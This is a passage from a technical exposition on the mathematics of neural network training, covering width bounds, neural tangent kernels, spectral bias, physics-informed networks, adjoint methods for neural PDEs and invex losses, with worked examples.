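The row for Allen-Zhu and colleagues follows the comparison by Du, Lee and colleagues, and its width grows slowly as the target loss ε shrinks. For a million images, n⁴ is 10²⁴. Allen-Zhu and colleagues concede that their polynomials are too large for practice and attribute most of the size to a worst-case treatment of ReLU. They also object that Du, Lee and colleagues prove only that λ is positive. If λ shrinks quickly with depth, a bound in powers of 1/λ requires a much larger width than it appears to. Their own bound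 uses the smallest distance between two inputs, which anyone can compute from the data.

The width in Liu and colleagues' theorem grows much faster than linearly in n, because |r(0)| and M, which the linear formula treats as constants, usually grow with n too. The radius of the ball grows with both, and the width formula contains that radius raised to the power 6H + 2.

Other theorems allow narrower networks in different settings. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (2025) reports that a network with one hidden layer is large enough if the square root of its number of parameters exceeds n. For logistic loss, which is common in classification, Ji and Telgarsky needed only a width polylogarithmic in n.

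Work from 2025 and 2026 has lowered the requirements further. *Label-NTK Alignments and A Tighter Convergence Bound in the NTK Regime* (2026) states convergence to a global minimiser at a width of order 1/λ², the same power of λ as the calculation for smooth activations above. *Checkable NTK Positivity and Finite-Width Gradient Descent for Scalar- and Vector-Valued PINNs* (2026) considers networks trained to satisfy linear differential equations at finitely many points. Its width condition has explicit constants, with a main term of about 634 · C²M²|r(0)|²/λ³, where C bounds how fast each unit's gradient changes. Like the calculation above, its proof tracks G instead of K, which saves a factor of about M²/λ.

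*Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (2026) contains a lemma showing that a width nearly linear in n is enough to bound the smallest eigenvalue from below. The lemma covers the random starting point, but an exit argument also has to control the eigenvalue along the path. *From Sublinear to Linear* (2025) uses regions where the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality holds locally, with a width of order H³ that does not depend on n. The number of examples still matters, because a positive smallest eigenvalue requires at least n parameters.

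All these bounds except the one for logistic loss depend on a positive smallest eigenvalue, directly or through the distance between inputs. Adding examples can lower that eigenvalue but not raise it, and when the data fill a continuous region, the kernel typically has no spectral gap.

### Assuming the bound along the whole trajectory

In *Global Convergence and Error Propagation in Neural Gradient Flows* (May 2026), Zheng, Wang and Yang avoid the large widths but need a stronger assumption. They train a network of fixed size in a sequence of outer steps. Each step minimises the loss plus a penalty |u − uₖ|²/(2h), which keeps the next function u close to the current network function uₖ, where h is the outer step size. Within each step, the parameters follow a Gauss–Newton flow, which multiplies the gradient by the inverse of GᵀG, so the result does not apply to plain gradient descent.

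The matrix GᵀG has one row per parameter, while K = GGᵀ has one row per data point. Zheng and colleagues assume that a single positive number bounds the smallest eigenvalue of GᵀG from below at every one of the infinitely many outer steps, along with several other uniform conditions. In the exit argument, the corresponding bound for K follows from conditions near the start. Their assumption also excludes redundant parameters. For example, if a hidden unit has output weight zero, changing its incoming weights doesn't change the function, so GᵀG has a zero eigenvalue. On a finite dataset, GᵀG can be positive definite only if there are no more parameters than data points, whereas K can be positive definite only if there are at least as many. Zheng and colleagues therefore work in a space of functions instead.

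Suppose the loss is half the squared distance between the network function and a target u*. The theorem then gives

|uₖ − u*| ≤ Δ + (1 + h)^(−k) · |u₀ − u*|,

where u₀ is the starting function of the exact scheme without a network. The second term goes to zero, but Δ remains. It must exceed (1 + h)/h times the largest error that the network makes in a single step when it approximates the exact update. With h = 0.1, that is a factor of 11. Even infinitely many steps bring the network only into a neighbourhood of the solution, unless it can represent every update exactly.

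### The objection that hidden features barely change

In the exit argument, each hidden unit moves by an amount of order N^(−1/2), so it responds to an input almost the same way after training as it did at the random start. The network then behaves like a linear model with fixed random features, which theorists call the lazy regime. One objection is that a theorem about this regime explains how a network fits its data but not how it learns useful features. Allen-Zhu and colleagues, whose own theorem belongs to this regime, cite a later result on three-layer residual networks that provably no kernel method can match.

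Jacot and colleagues answer the charge that the hidden layer contributes nothing. Each unit changes less as width grows, but the combined change of all the units remains significant and allows the lower layers to learn. In the network of Du, Poczós and colleagues, for example, the output weights are fixed, so all the fitting comes from changes in the hidden weights. The reply is partial because the infinite-width kernel, which determines what the network predicts on new inputs, still depends only on the architecture and the random start, and training does not adapt it to the targets.

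The exit argument requires only that the kernel's smallest eigenvalue stay above half its starting value, so the kernel doesn't have to be constant. Liu and colleagues give an example in which the network's output passes through a nonlinear function whose slope has absolute value at least ρ. The kernel then generally changes during training, however wide the network is, but its smallest eigenvalue is at least ρ² times that of the same network without the function. The hidden units still move very little.

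Convergence to a global minimiser is harder to prove when the units move further. *Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures* (2026) covers training outside the lazy regime and allows some layers to be narrow, but proves only that gradient descent reaches the neighbourhood of a stationary point. The paper separately shows that exact stationary points outside an exceptional set are global minimisers, but not that gradient descent avoids that set. Global convergence theorems for hidden units that move far use other methods, which describe how the whole population of units evolves.

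## What changes when the kernel's eigenvalues shrink towards zero?

The first-exit argument needs a positive smallest eigenvalue, so it only works for a finite list of examples. When a network has to match a function everywhere on a region, or satisfy a differential equation at every point of it, there are infinitely many examples. The residual is then a function r(x), and the loss is an integral:

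J = ½ ∫ r(x)² dx = ½|r|².

The difficulty already arises with large finite samples. Suppose the loss is an average over n examples, so that the residual obeys dr/ds = −(1/n)Kr. The n eigenvalues of K/n add up to the average diagonal entry of K. If that average is 2, the smallest eigenvalue of K/n is at most 2/n, which is 0.002 for 1,000 examples and goes to zero as n grows.

### The kernel at infinite width

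On a continuous region, the kernel acts on functions through an integral operator T:

(Tr)(x) = ∫ K(x, y) r(y) dy.

The proofs discussed here scale the network's output by N^(−β), where ½ < β < 1, and multiply the learning rate by N^(2β−1). The derivative of the output with respect to an output weight cᵢ is N^(−β) σ(wᵢ·x + bᵢ), so cᵢ moves at a rate of order N^(2β−1) · N^(−β) = N^(β−1). Over a fixed training time, this movement goes to zero as the width N grows. Together, the N small changes still change the output by an amount of order N · N^(−β) · N^(β−1) = 1.

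Since the units barely move, the kernel stays close to its starting value. With the learning-rate factor included, that value approaches an expectation over the random starting weights as N grows:

K(x, y) = E[σ(w·x + b) σ(w·y + b) + c² σ′(w·x + b) σ′(w·y + b) (x·y + 1)].

The first term of the frozen kernel comes from training the output weights, and the second from training the incoming weights and biases. For a fixed training time, Riedl and colleagues bound the expected error from using this kernel by a constant times (N^(−(1−β)) + N^(−1/2)). The N^(−(1−β)) part comes from the movement of the weights, and the N^(−1/2) part from having only N random units.

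As the number of units N grows, the random starting output, which has size N^(½−β), vanishes only if β > ½, and the movement of each weight vanishes only if β < 1. With β = ¾ and 10,000 units, both are of order 0.1. *Normalization effects on shallow neural networks and related asymptotic expansions* (2020) studies this range of β and relates it to its two endpoints, the Xavier scaling β = ½ and the mean-field scaling β = 1.

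In the infinite-width limit, the network's output starts at zero, and the residual r of an ordinary regression problem obeys dr/ds = −αTr, where T is a constant operator. In the theorems below, the width goes to infinity first and the training time afterwards.

### Positive eigenvalues without a gap

The limiting kernel K is symmetric and bounded, so the double integral of K² over a bounded region is finite. The operator T with this kernel is compact and has orthogonal eigenfunctions e₁, e₂, … of norm one, with Teₖ = λₖeₖ. Every square-integrable function is a sum of multiples of these eigenfunctions. The squares of the eigenvalues add up to the double integral of K², so the eigenvalues tend to zero. For example, if the integral is 1, at most 10,000 eigenvalues can be 0.01 or larger.

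None of them equals zero, however. Write (u, v) for the integral of the product uv. Inserting the formula for K gives

(r, Tr) ≥ E[(∫ σ(w·x + b) r(x) dx)²],

because the terms left out are squares too. Suppose the left-hand side is zero for some r. The starting distribution gives positive probability to every region of weights, and the inner integral depends continuously on them, so this integral must vanish for all w and b. The function r is then orthogonal to every possible hidden unit and hence to every network f, which gives

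|r − f|² = |r|² + |f|² ≥ |r|².

No network would then approximate r better than the zero function does. But Cybenko and Hornik showed that networks can approximate any square-integrable function as closely as desired, so r must be zero. Riedl and colleagues use this argument to prove that T is positive definite.

Ordinary regression at infinite width has no bad stationary points, because one would need a nonzero residual r with Tr = 0. This argument relies on infinite width. A network with finitely many parameters has a kernel with only finitely many nonzero eigenvalues, so at any given moment there are infinitely many directions in which the residual cannot change.

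The first-exit proof still fails, because it requires a positive lower bound on the kernel's eigenvalues. If the only lower bound is zero, the proof's bound on the distance travelled is infinite and its exponential bound on the residual reduces to |r(s)| ≤ |r(0)|.

The small eigenvalues typically belong to eigenfunctions that oscillate rapidly. K(x, y) varies smoothly with y, so positive and negative parts of a rapid oscillation nearly cancel in the integral. Gradient descent therefore learns fine detail slowly, which theorists call spectral bias. *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning* (2019) reviews Bietti and Mairal's analysis of how the eigenvalues decay for inputs on a sphere.

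### Convergence without a uniform rate

When T is constant, the eigenfunctions split the training equation into separate equations. Let hₖ = (r, eₖ) be the component of the residual along eₖ. With a learning rate of 1,

dhₖ/ds = −λₖhₖ, so hₖ(s) = hₖ(0) · e^(−λₖs),

and the loss is

J(s) = ½ Σₖ hₖ(0)² · e^(−2λₖs).

Every term goes to zero, but that alone doesn't guarantee that their infinite sum does. The starting loss is finite, so for any ε > 0, the components beyond some index m together contribute less than ε to it. These components never grow, so their contribution stays below ε. The first m components all decay exponentially, so their contribution eventually falls below ε too. The loss therefore eventually falls below 2ε for every ε, so it goes to zero.

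The speed of convergence depends on the starting residual. In one example, λₖ = 1/k² and hₖ(0)² = 1/k². The kernel π²(min(x, y) − xy) on the interval from 0 to 1 has these eigenvalues, with eigenfunctions √2 sin(kπx), and serves here as a simple stand-in for a network's kernel. The starting residual is then the straight line (π/√2)(1 − x).

For large s, the sum over k is close to an integral. Substituting v = 1/k gives

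J(s) ≈ ½ ∫ e^(−2sv²) dv = ¼ √(π/(2s)), with the integral running from zero to infinity.

The loss falls from 0.82 at the start to 0.031 at s = 100 and 0.0031 at s = 10,000. At s = 100, components with k far below 14 have almost vanished, while those with k far above 14 have hardly changed.

The table shows how much the starting coefficients matter when the eigenvalues are still 1/k².

| Squared starting coefficients | For large s, the loss falls like | Training time needed to halve the loss |
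|---|---|---|
| 1/k⁴ | s^(−3/2) | 1.6 times as long |
| 1/k² | s^(−1/2) | 4 times as long |
| 1/k^1.1 | s^(−0.05) | about a million times as long |

No single rate holds for all starting points. If the residual starts as eₖ with k = 1,000, it still has 99% of its size at s = 10,000, and it decays even more slowly for larger k. Getting a rate requires knowing how much of the target lies along eigenfunctions with small eigenvalues.

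### Weak and strong convergence

A residual converges strongly to zero if its size |r| goes to zero. It converges weakly to zero if (r, φ) goes to zero for every fixed square-integrable test function φ. Strong convergence implies weak convergence, and the two are equivalent with finitely many examples but not for functions.

The eigenfunctions e₁, e₂, … converge weakly to zero, although each has norm one. For any fixed test function φ, the squares of the inner products (φ, eₖ) add up to |φ|², which is finite, so (φ, eₖ) goes to zero as k grows. For example, if eₖ = √2 sin(kπx) and φ = 1, the inner product is only about 0.009 at k = 101, because the positive and negative parts of the integral nearly cancel.

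The same sequence shows what can go wrong in a convergence proof. The loss falls at the rate αQ, where the dissipation is now Q = (r, Tr). For r = eₖ it equals

(eₖ, Teₖ) = λₖ,

which goes to zero as k grows, while the loss ½|eₖ|² stays at ½. A proof that the dissipation vanishes therefore does not show that the error does. With finitely many examples and a positive smallest eigenvalue, the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality rules this out.

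If the dissipation Q goes to zero and the residual r stays bounded, the residual still converges weakly to zero. Since Q = Σ λₖhₖ² and every λₖ is positive, each component hₖ must go to zero. Any test function is close to a combination of finitely many eigenfunctions, and the bound on |r| controls the remaining error. Riedl and colleagues use a step of this kind to prove the weak convergence in their theorem.

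Regression with a frozen kernel avoids the problem because each component of the residual shrinks independently. If the components interacted, the residual could resemble e₁ at one time, then e₂, then e₃, and so on. Every component would go to zero, but the loss would stay at ½.

### Networks that solve linear differential equations

Jiang, Sirignano and Cohen, in *Global Convergence of Deep Galerkin and PINNs Methods*, applied the eigenfunction method to networks that solve differential equations. The first version appeared in 2023, and the SIAM Journal on Financial Mathematics published the paper in May 2026. It considers equations of the form

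Au = g inside a bounded region, with u = 0 on its boundary,

where A is a linear operator with derivatives up to second order, such as A = −d²/dx² in one dimension. Subtracting a known function with the right boundary values reduces other boundary conditions to this case.

The deep Galerkin method and physics-informed neural networks (PINNs) both train a network f to satisfy such an equation. The residual is r = Af − g, which can be computed without knowing the solution u. Jiang and colleagues multiply a network with one hidden layer by a fixed function χ that vanishes on the boundary, for example 1 − |x|² on the unit ball. The product therefore satisfies the boundary condition throughout training.

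They use gradient flow with clipping, which caps large values in the gradient. The caps become looser as the width grows and have no effect in the limit. They prove that at every fixed training time, the network and its first two derivatives converge to an infinite-width limit, which follows

df/ds = −Ur.

The operator U has the kernel

U(x, y) = E[∇A(χcσ)(x) · ∇(χcσ)(y)],

where ∇ takes derivatives with respect to the weights of a single hidden unit. This kernel measures how correcting the residual at x changes the network's output at y. It isn't symmetric, because A acts on only one of the two factors. Applying A to both sides of the equation gives

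dr/ds = −AUr,

and the kernel of AU is symmetric because A now acts on both factors. It is also constant during training, because A is linear and the weights of the infinitely wide network stay at their starting distribution. The residual therefore obeys the same kind of equation as in regression.

Unlike T, the operator AU can have zero eigenvalues, and a residual component along an eigenfunction with eigenvalue zero would never shrink. Jiang and colleagues prove that the residual has no such component if the equation has a solution u. If AUh = 0, then h must be orthogonal to A(χσ) for every hidden unit σ, as in the argument for T. Sums of the functions χσ approximate every function that vanishes on the boundary and has two square-integrable derivatives, so h is orthogonal to Av for every such function v. The residual r = Af − Au = A(f − u) has this form, so h is orthogonal to it.

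All remaining components decay like e^(−λₖs), and the residual converges strongly to zero. As in regression, there is no uniform rate because there is no spectral gap. An earlier analysis assumed that A has the same eigenfunctions as the network's kernel, but Jiang and colleagues do not. The eigenfunctions in a simple heat equation are typically sine functions, but those of a tanh network's kernel are not.

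The condition that a solution exists can fail. If A sends every function to zero and g is not zero, there is no solution, the gradient is zero, and the network never changes.

To prove that f also approaches u, Jiang and colleagues assume that A has a bounded inverse, so that for some constant C,

|f − u| ≤ C · |A(f − u)| = C · |r|.

For A = −d²/dx² on the interval from 0 to 1, C is 1/π², so the error in the solution is at most about a tenth of the residual. They note that uniformly elliptic second-order equations, which include this one, naturally have the property. One exception is the operator d²/dx² + π² on the same interval, which sends sin(πx) to zero, so the residual does not determine how much of that function the network contains.

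The paper also covers PINNs that receive measurements of the solution at finitely many points. The residual then consists of a function and a list of measurement errors, and the proof still works with a larger operator. The loss for the equation still covers the whole region. If training checked the equation only at a fixed set of points, a network could satisfy it exactly at those points and be unrelated to the solution elsewhere. Several other convergence proofs for PINNs use a fixed set of points because they can then assume that the kernel matrix is positive definite.

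### Faster decay with second-order methods

The slow components are a property of gradient descent as well as of the problem. The regularised Gauss–Newton method, which inverts γ + GᵀG instead of GᵀG for some γ > 0, changes each eigenvalue λ in the infinite-width limit to

λ/(γ + λ).

For γ = 0.01 and λₖ = 1/k², the new value is 0.99 at k = 1 and 0.5 at k = 10. At k = 100 it is about 0.01, a hundred times the original eigenvalue.

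On a finite dataset, a small enough γ brings all the new eigenvalues close to one. *Convergence Analysis of Newton's Method for Neural Networks in the Overparameterized Limit* (Riedl, Spiliopoulos and Sirignano, 2026) proves that in this case Newton's method, which uses the full matrix of second derivatives, converges exponentially and uniformly across frequencies.

On a continuous region, the new eigenvalues λ/(γ + λ) still accumulate at zero, because they are close to λ/γ when λ is much smaller than γ. Riedl, Sirignano and Spiliopoulos (2026), in *Global Convergence of Second-Order Methods for Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, study both methods on linear second-order equations and show that the methods have the same infinite-width limit. They prove that the residual converges strongly to zero and that a small γ speeds up any fixed number of leading components, but they obtain no uniform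 rate for all components. In a continuous-time version of the worked example with γ = 0.01, the loss at s = 100 is about 0.0031 instead of 0.031, but it still falls like s^(−1/2).

### Kernels that change with the solution

The eigenfunction proof requires an operator that stays fixed throughout training. If the differential equation is nonlinear, how a small change in the network affects the residual depends on the current network function. Sirignano and colleagues point out that the eigenvalues and eigenfunctions then change during training, and that some eigenvalues may be zero.

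If eₖ itself depends on s, the component hₖ = (r, eₖ) obeys

dhₖ/ds = −λₖhₖ + (r, deₖ/ds).

The extra term can move part of the residual between components, including from fast ones to slow ones. The bound |hₖ(s)| ≤ |hₖ(0)| therefore no longer holds, and the argument that the sum goes to zero depended on it.

Requiring the eigenvalues to stay positive throughout training does not repair the proof. Suppose the operator is always positive definite with eigenvalues 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, but the direction each eigenvalue belongs to changes over time. The residual starts along e₁, which has eigenvalue 1 during the first unit of training time, 1/4 during the second, 1/9 during the third, and so on, while the other directions exchange eigenvalues accordingly. The eigenvalues that act on the residual add up to only π²/6 over all of training, so the residual never falls below e^(−π²/6), or about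 19%, of its initial size.

A proof for a nonlinear equation therefore has to rule out this behaviour another way. The same difficulty arises when a network is one term in a nonlinear differential equation, as in the work of Riedl and colleagues. At infinite width, their operator T does not change during training. But T acts on the solution of a second differential equation instead of directly on the residual, and that equation does change.

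## Why can a non-convex problem have no bad stationary points when the network sits inside a differential equation?

A neural PDE is a partial differential equation in which a neural network represents an unknown term. Training adjusts the network's output g until the solution u of the equation matches observed data h. If the equation is nonlinear, u depends nonlinearly on g, and the loss is not convex in g even when the network is infinitely wide. The loss still has no bad stationary points, because its gradient with respect to g solves a linear equation whose source term is the residual u − h. That gradient can be zero everywhere only if the residual is too.

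### The model and its uses

The equation that Riedl and colleagues study has the form

∂u/∂t = −Au + q(u) + g(t, x)

on a bounded region, for physical times t from 0 to t₁. The solution starts from a given function and stays zero on the boundary. A is a linear operator with derivatives up to second order, and for A = −Δ the term −Au describes diffusion. The function q is known and nonlinear. The source g is a network with one hidden layer whose input is the point (t, x). The loss is

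J = ½ ∫∫ (u − h)² dx dt.

Physical time and training time are unrelated. At each training time s there is a solution u over all physical times, and training changes the whole solution at once.

Scientists use such models when they know most of an equation but not all of it. In a March 2026 article for Oxford Mathematics, Riedl gives the example of weather forecasting, where the large-scale equations are known but even supercomputers cannot fully resolve processes inside clouds. A network can represent the missing part while the known physics stays unchanged.

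Turbulence is another example. Engineers often solve equations for the time-averaged flow, which takes over ten billion times less computation than simulating every eddy. Averaging leaves an unknown term, the Reynolds stress, which they have to model. *Deep Learning-based Algebraic Reynolds Stress Closures for RANS Simulations of Turbulent Flows* (Dehtyriov, MacArt and Sirignano, 2026) uses a network to supply the coefficients of an algebraic equation for this stress. The network is trained through the flow equations, so its inputs during training come from the solver's own approximate flow, as they do in use. Fitting the network to stresses computed from accurate simulations would be simpler, but the flows it was fitted to would then differ from those it receives in use. With one or two training flows, the method reduced the average velocity error on other flows by a factor of two to four.

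Dehtyriov and colleagues work with steady flow equations, which are not covered by the convergence theorem they cite from Riedl and colleagues. They also tested a network that acts as a source term, trained through the solver in the same way. It did not improve on the standard turbulence model for both types of flow in the test. A guarantee that a source-term network fits its training data would not ensure that it is accurate on new flows.

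### The adjoint of an ordinary differential equation

The gradient is easiest to derive without the space variable. Let x(t) solve

x′ = q(x) + g(t), with x(0) fixed,

and let the loss be J = ½ ∫ (x − h)² dt. Change the source from g to g + εψ for some function ψ, and let y be the derivative of x with respect to ε at ε = 0. Differentiating the equation gives

y′ = q′(x) y + ψ, with y(0) = 0,

and the loss changes at the rate ∫ (x − h) y dt. This formula is correct but inconvenient, because every new ψ requires another solution y.

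The adjoint p removes the need for y. It solves a linear equation that runs backwards from the final time:

−p′ = q′(x) p + (x − h), with p(t₁) = 0.

Inserting this into the rate of change and integrating by parts gives

∫ (x − h) y dt = ∫ (−p′ − q′(x)p) y dt = ∫ p (y′ − q′(x)y) dt = ∫ pψ dt.

The boundary terms vanish because y is zero at the start and p is zero at the end. The adjoint p is therefore the gradient of the loss with respect to the source, so p(t) is the rate at which the loss rises per unit of source added at time t.

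For example, let q(x) = sin x, x(0) = π/2, t₁ = 1 and g = −1. Then q(π/2) = 1 cancels g, so x stays at π/2. Suppose the target h is constant and lies 10 below x. Since q′(π/2) = 0, the adjoint equation reduces to −p′ = 10, which gives p = 10(1 − t). Changing the source affects the loss most at t = 0, because the change alters the whole path, and has no effect at t = 1. Raising the source by a small constant ε increases the loss by about 5ε, since ∫₀¹ p dt = 5.

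### One linear equation for all parameters

The same steps work for the PDE. The adjoint û solves

−∂û/∂t + A*û − q′(u)û = u − h,

with û = 0 on the boundary and at the final time t₁. The operator A* is the adjoint of A, which satisfies (A*v, w) = (v, Aw) for functions that vanish on the boundary. For A = −Δ the two are the same. If θᵢ is one of the network's parameters, changing it changes the source by ∂g/∂θᵢ per unit, so

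∂J/∂θᵢ = ∫∫ (∂g/∂θᵢ) û dx dt.

Without the adjoint method, computing a gradient would require solving a separate linear PDE for ∂u/∂θᵢ for each parameter θᵢ. In two space dimensions, a hidden unit has five parameters: an output weight, a weight for physical time, two weights for position and a bias. A network with 5,000 units would therefore need 25,000 PDE solutions per gradient. Perturbing each parameter in turn and solving the original equation again would take a similar amount of computation. The adjoint method solves the original equation forwards once and the adjoint equation backwards once, then computes an integral for each parameter. It is the continuous counterpart of backpropagation, the standard way of computing gradients in neural networks.

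The adjoint can often use the same software as the original equation. In the turbulence solver of Dehtyriov and colleagues, for instance, one step solves a Poisson equation for the pressure. The corresponding adjoint step is another Poisson equation, so the same fast solver handles both. Their method needs memory proportional to the number of grid points, regardless of how many iterations the solver takes. Ordinary backpropagation through the solver stores every iteration and failed at the grid sizes they needed.

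### Why the loss is not convex

The loss is a convex function of the solution u, since it is half the squared distance from h. If q is linear, u is an affine function of the source g (a linear function plus a constant), so the loss is also convex in g. *PDE-constrained Models with Neural Network Terms* (2021) applied the adjoint method to such a case, a linear elliptic equation, which has no physical time.

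A nonlinear q adds a second contribution to the curvature of the loss. In the ordinary differential equation, let z be the second derivative of x with respect to ε. It satisfies z′ = q′(x)z + q″(x)y², so it obeys the same linear equation as y but with q″(x)y² in place of ψ. The adjoint formula therefore gives ∫ (x − h) z dt = ∫ p q″(x) y² dt, and the second derivative of the loss is

d²J/dε² = ∫ (1 + q″(x) p) y² dt.

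The first term is never negative, but the second can be. In the example above, q″(π/2) = −1 and p = 10(1 − t). A constant change of source, ψ = 1, gives y = t, so the second derivative is

∫ [1 − 10(1 − t)] t² dt = 1/3 − 10/12 = −½,

with the integral running from 0 to 1. The loss curves downwards in this direction, so it is not convex. This calculation involves no network at all, so extra width cannot remove the negative curvature.

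The formula also shows that the curvature can be negative only if q″p < −1 at some times, which requires an adjoint p that is not small. If p is zero everywhere, the second derivative is ∫ y² dt, which is never negative.

Christof and Hafemeyer (2020), in *On the Nonuniqueness and Instability of Solutions of Tracking-Type Optimal Control Problems*, prove a general result that implies non-convexity. They add a penalty to the data misfit for the squared distance between the source and some preferred source. Minimising the sum amounts to finding the point on the graph of the map from g to u that is nearest to the pair formed by the preferred source and the data. If every such pair had only one nearest point, the graph would have to be convex, and the map would then be affine. So for any non-affine map that preserves weak convergence, some choice of data and preferred source gives at least two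 global minimisers. The result applies to the parabolic equation here because diffusion smooths out rapid oscillations of the source.

If the loss without the penalty were convex for all data h, adding the penalty would make it strictly convex, so it would have at most one minimiser. Therefore, for every nonlinear equation of this kind, the loss without the penalty is non-convex for some h.

### Why a vanishing gradient means a perfect fit

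Suppose no small change to the source alters the loss to first order. Then ∫∫ ûψ dx dt = 0 for every ψ, so û is zero everywhere. The left-hand side of the adjoint equation is linear in û, so it is zero too. The right-hand side is the residual, which must therefore be zero, giving u = h.

The argument works for any q for which the equations make sense, because the nonlinearity enters the adjoint equation only through the term q′(u)û. If û is zero, this term is zero and cannot balance a nonzero residual, even when q is steep or curved enough to make the loss non-convex.

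A function of one variable has the same combination of properties. Let

J(g) = ½ φ(g)², with φ(g) = g + 0.9 sin g.

The derivative of J is φφ′. Since φ′ = 1 + 0.9 cos g is always at least 0.1, the only stationary point is g = 0, where the loss is zero. But at g = π/2 the second derivative is

φ′² + φφ″ = 1 − 0.9 · (π/2 + 0.9) ≈ −1.2.

As a function of v = φ(g), the loss is the parabola ½v². Changing the variable from v to g changes the parabola's shape but adds no stationary points, because φ′ is never zero. In the earlier two-parameter example, the gradient of ab is zero at a = b = 0. In the neural PDE, the solution u corresponds to v, and the equation gives the source g that produces u as g = ∂u/∂t + Au − q(u).

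Mathematicians call functions of this kind invex. The definition, as given by Nishioka (2025), in *Revisiting Invex Functions*, requires a vector-valued function η such that

J(y) − J(x) ≥ ∇J(x) · η(x, y)

for all x and y. Convex functions satisfy this with η = y − x. A differentiable function is invex if and only if every stationary point is a global minimiser. The Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality is a stronger property, and *Linear Convergence of Gradient and Proximal-Gradient Methods Under the Polyak-Łojasiewicz Condition* (2016) gives x² + 3 sin²x as a non-convex function that satisfies it. The function ½φ² satisfies it too, with constant m = 0.01. The neural PDE loss is invex in the source but cannot satisfy a version of the inequality for network training, because the kernel operator T has eigenvalues arbitrarily close to zero.

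### Three limits of the argument

The argument assumes that the source can be changed arbitrarily, but a finite network cannot produce every change. As in regression, its gradient can therefore vanish while û does not. Riedl and colleagues note that a network of finite width may converge only to a local minimiser.

The loss must also contain no other terms. If training adds a penalty (ν/2)|g|², the gradient with respect to the source becomes û + νg, which can vanish while û and the residual are nonzero. Nishioka gives a simple example of two invex functions whose sum is not invex. A penalty can destroy invexity in this way. For example, adding 0.05(g − 10)² to ½φ² creates a local minimum near g = 3.62, where the total is about 7.17. The global minimum is near g = 0.28, where the total is about 4.86. Gradient descent from g = 4 converges to the minimum near g = 3.62.

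Finally, there may be no stationary point. In the ordinary differential equation above, the target is 10 below the fixed starting value, so no source fits it exactly. A strong negative source at the beginning can bring x down as fast as desired, so the loss has an infimum of zero but no minimiser. Riedl and colleagues allow such targets, because they require h to be continuous and square-integrable but not to be the solution for some source.

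A function without stationary points is invex by definition, but gradient flow can still fail to minimise it. For example, take

J(x, y) = e^(−x) + ½(y³ − 3y − 3)².

The derivative with respect to x is never zero, so J has no stationary points. If the flow starts at (0, 0), x goes to infinity and y goes to −1, the local minimum of the earlier cubic model. The loss tends to ½, although its infimum is zero. A convergence proof for the neural PDE therefore also has to show that the gradient vanishes along the training path in a suitable sense.

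### How fast the loss falls

At finite width, each parameter moves at the rate −αN^(2β−1) ∂J/∂θᵢ. Multiplying by ∂g/∂θᵢ and adding over all parameters gives the rate of change of the source. As the width goes to infinity, it becomes

dg/ds = −αTû,

where T is the same fixed kernel operator as in regression, now applied to the adjoint instead of the residual. Riedl and colleagues prove that the source, the solution and the adjoint all converge to this limit over any fixed training time.

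Since û is the gradient of the loss with respect to the source, the chain rule gives

dJ/ds = (û, dg/ds) = −α (û, Tû) = −αQ.

The dissipation is now Q = (û, Tû). T is positive definite, so Q is zero only if û is zero, which requires u = h. The loss therefore strictly decreases unless the fit is already perfect.

The residual r = u − h obeys an equation of the familiar form. Write B for the linear operator that turns a small change of the source into the resulting change of u. The adjoint is then û = B*r, and

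dr/ds = −α BTB* r.

The operator BTB* replaces the tangent kernel. It is positive definite at every training time, since B*r = 0 implies r = 0. But it has no spectral gap, and B changes during training because it depends on q′(u), so positive eigenvalues alone do not force the residual to zero. In the one-variable example, the equation simplifies to dφ/ds = −φ′²φ, and the lower bound φ′² ≥ 0.01 forces φ to zero.

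### A bound on the adjoint for all training time

A further difficulty is that the source g might grow without limit as training time goes to infinity. A bound on the adjoint that depends on the size of g would then be useless. An energy estimate, which tracks the squared size of a solution through physical time, gives a bound that depends only on the loss.

Take A = −κΔ with κ > 0, and suppose that |q′| is at most c. Let E(t) be the integral of û² over space at physical time t, and R(t) the integral of r². Multiplying the adjoint equation by 2û and integrating over space gives

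−dE/dt = −2κ ∫ |∇û|² dx + 2 ∫ q′(u) û² dx + 2 ∫ rû dx.

The diffusion term is never positive and can be dropped. The second term is at most 2cE. The third is at most R + E, because 2rû ≤ r² + û². Together,

−dE/dt ≤ (2c + 1)E + R.

E is zero at the final time. Going backwards from there, it can grow at most exponentially, with R as its only source. Grönwall's inequality, which turns a differential inequality of this kind into an explicit bound, gives

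E(t) ≤ e^((2c+1)t₁) · ∫ R dt = 2J(s) · e^((2c+1)t₁) ≤ 2J(0) · e^((2c+1)t₁).

The last step relies on the loss never rising during training. The final bound contains neither g nor s, so it holds for all training times. With c = 1 and t₁ = 1, E never exceeds about 40 times the starting loss. With c = 10, the factor is about 2.6 billion, which is still enough for a limit theorem but too large to give a useful estimate of training time.

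For general operators A, Riedl and colleagues obtain a similar bound that also controls the space derivatives of û. Their published lemma bounds the norm instead of its square, but this changes only a constant.

### The assumptions of the theorem

The table lists the main assumptions and their roles.

| Assumption | Role |
|---|---|
| Finite physical time and a bounded region with a smooth boundary | keeps the exponential factor in the energy estimate finite and gives the solutions enough smoothness |
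| Diffusion in every direction, with bounded coefficients | prevents A from amplifying the adjoint without limit |
| Bounded q′ | bounds the adjoint |
| Bounded q″ | limits how much the adjoint equation changes when u changes |
| A bounded, non-constant activation whose derivative is bounded and Lipschitz continuous | bounds the kernel and ensures that hidden units can approximate every source |
| Random output weights with mean zero and bounded size, independent of the other weights | makes the starting source vanish at infinite width |
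| Other starting weights that cover the whole space | makes T positive definite |
| A decreasing learning rate with infinite effective time and finite ∫ α² ds | lets training continue long enough and controls the movement of the weights |

Tanh qualifies, but ReLU does not, because it is unbounded and its derivative jumps. The distribution of starting weights must also cover the whole space, which a Gaussian does and a uniform distribution on a box does not. This requirement is stricter than necessary for tanh, because the integral of a tanh unit against a fixed function is analytic in the unit's weights, so if it vanishes throughout a box, it vanishes everywhere.

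The bounds on q are more restrictive. A cubic nonlinearity, as in the Allen–Cahn equation for phase separation, has unbounded first and second derivatives, so the numerical test that Riedl and colleagues run on this equation lies outside their theorem. The energy estimate needs only an upper bound on q′, which q(u) = u − u³ satisfies because q′ = 1 − 3u² never exceeds 1. But the proof also needs a bound on q″ to show that Q cannot change too quickly, and q″ = −6u is unbounded.

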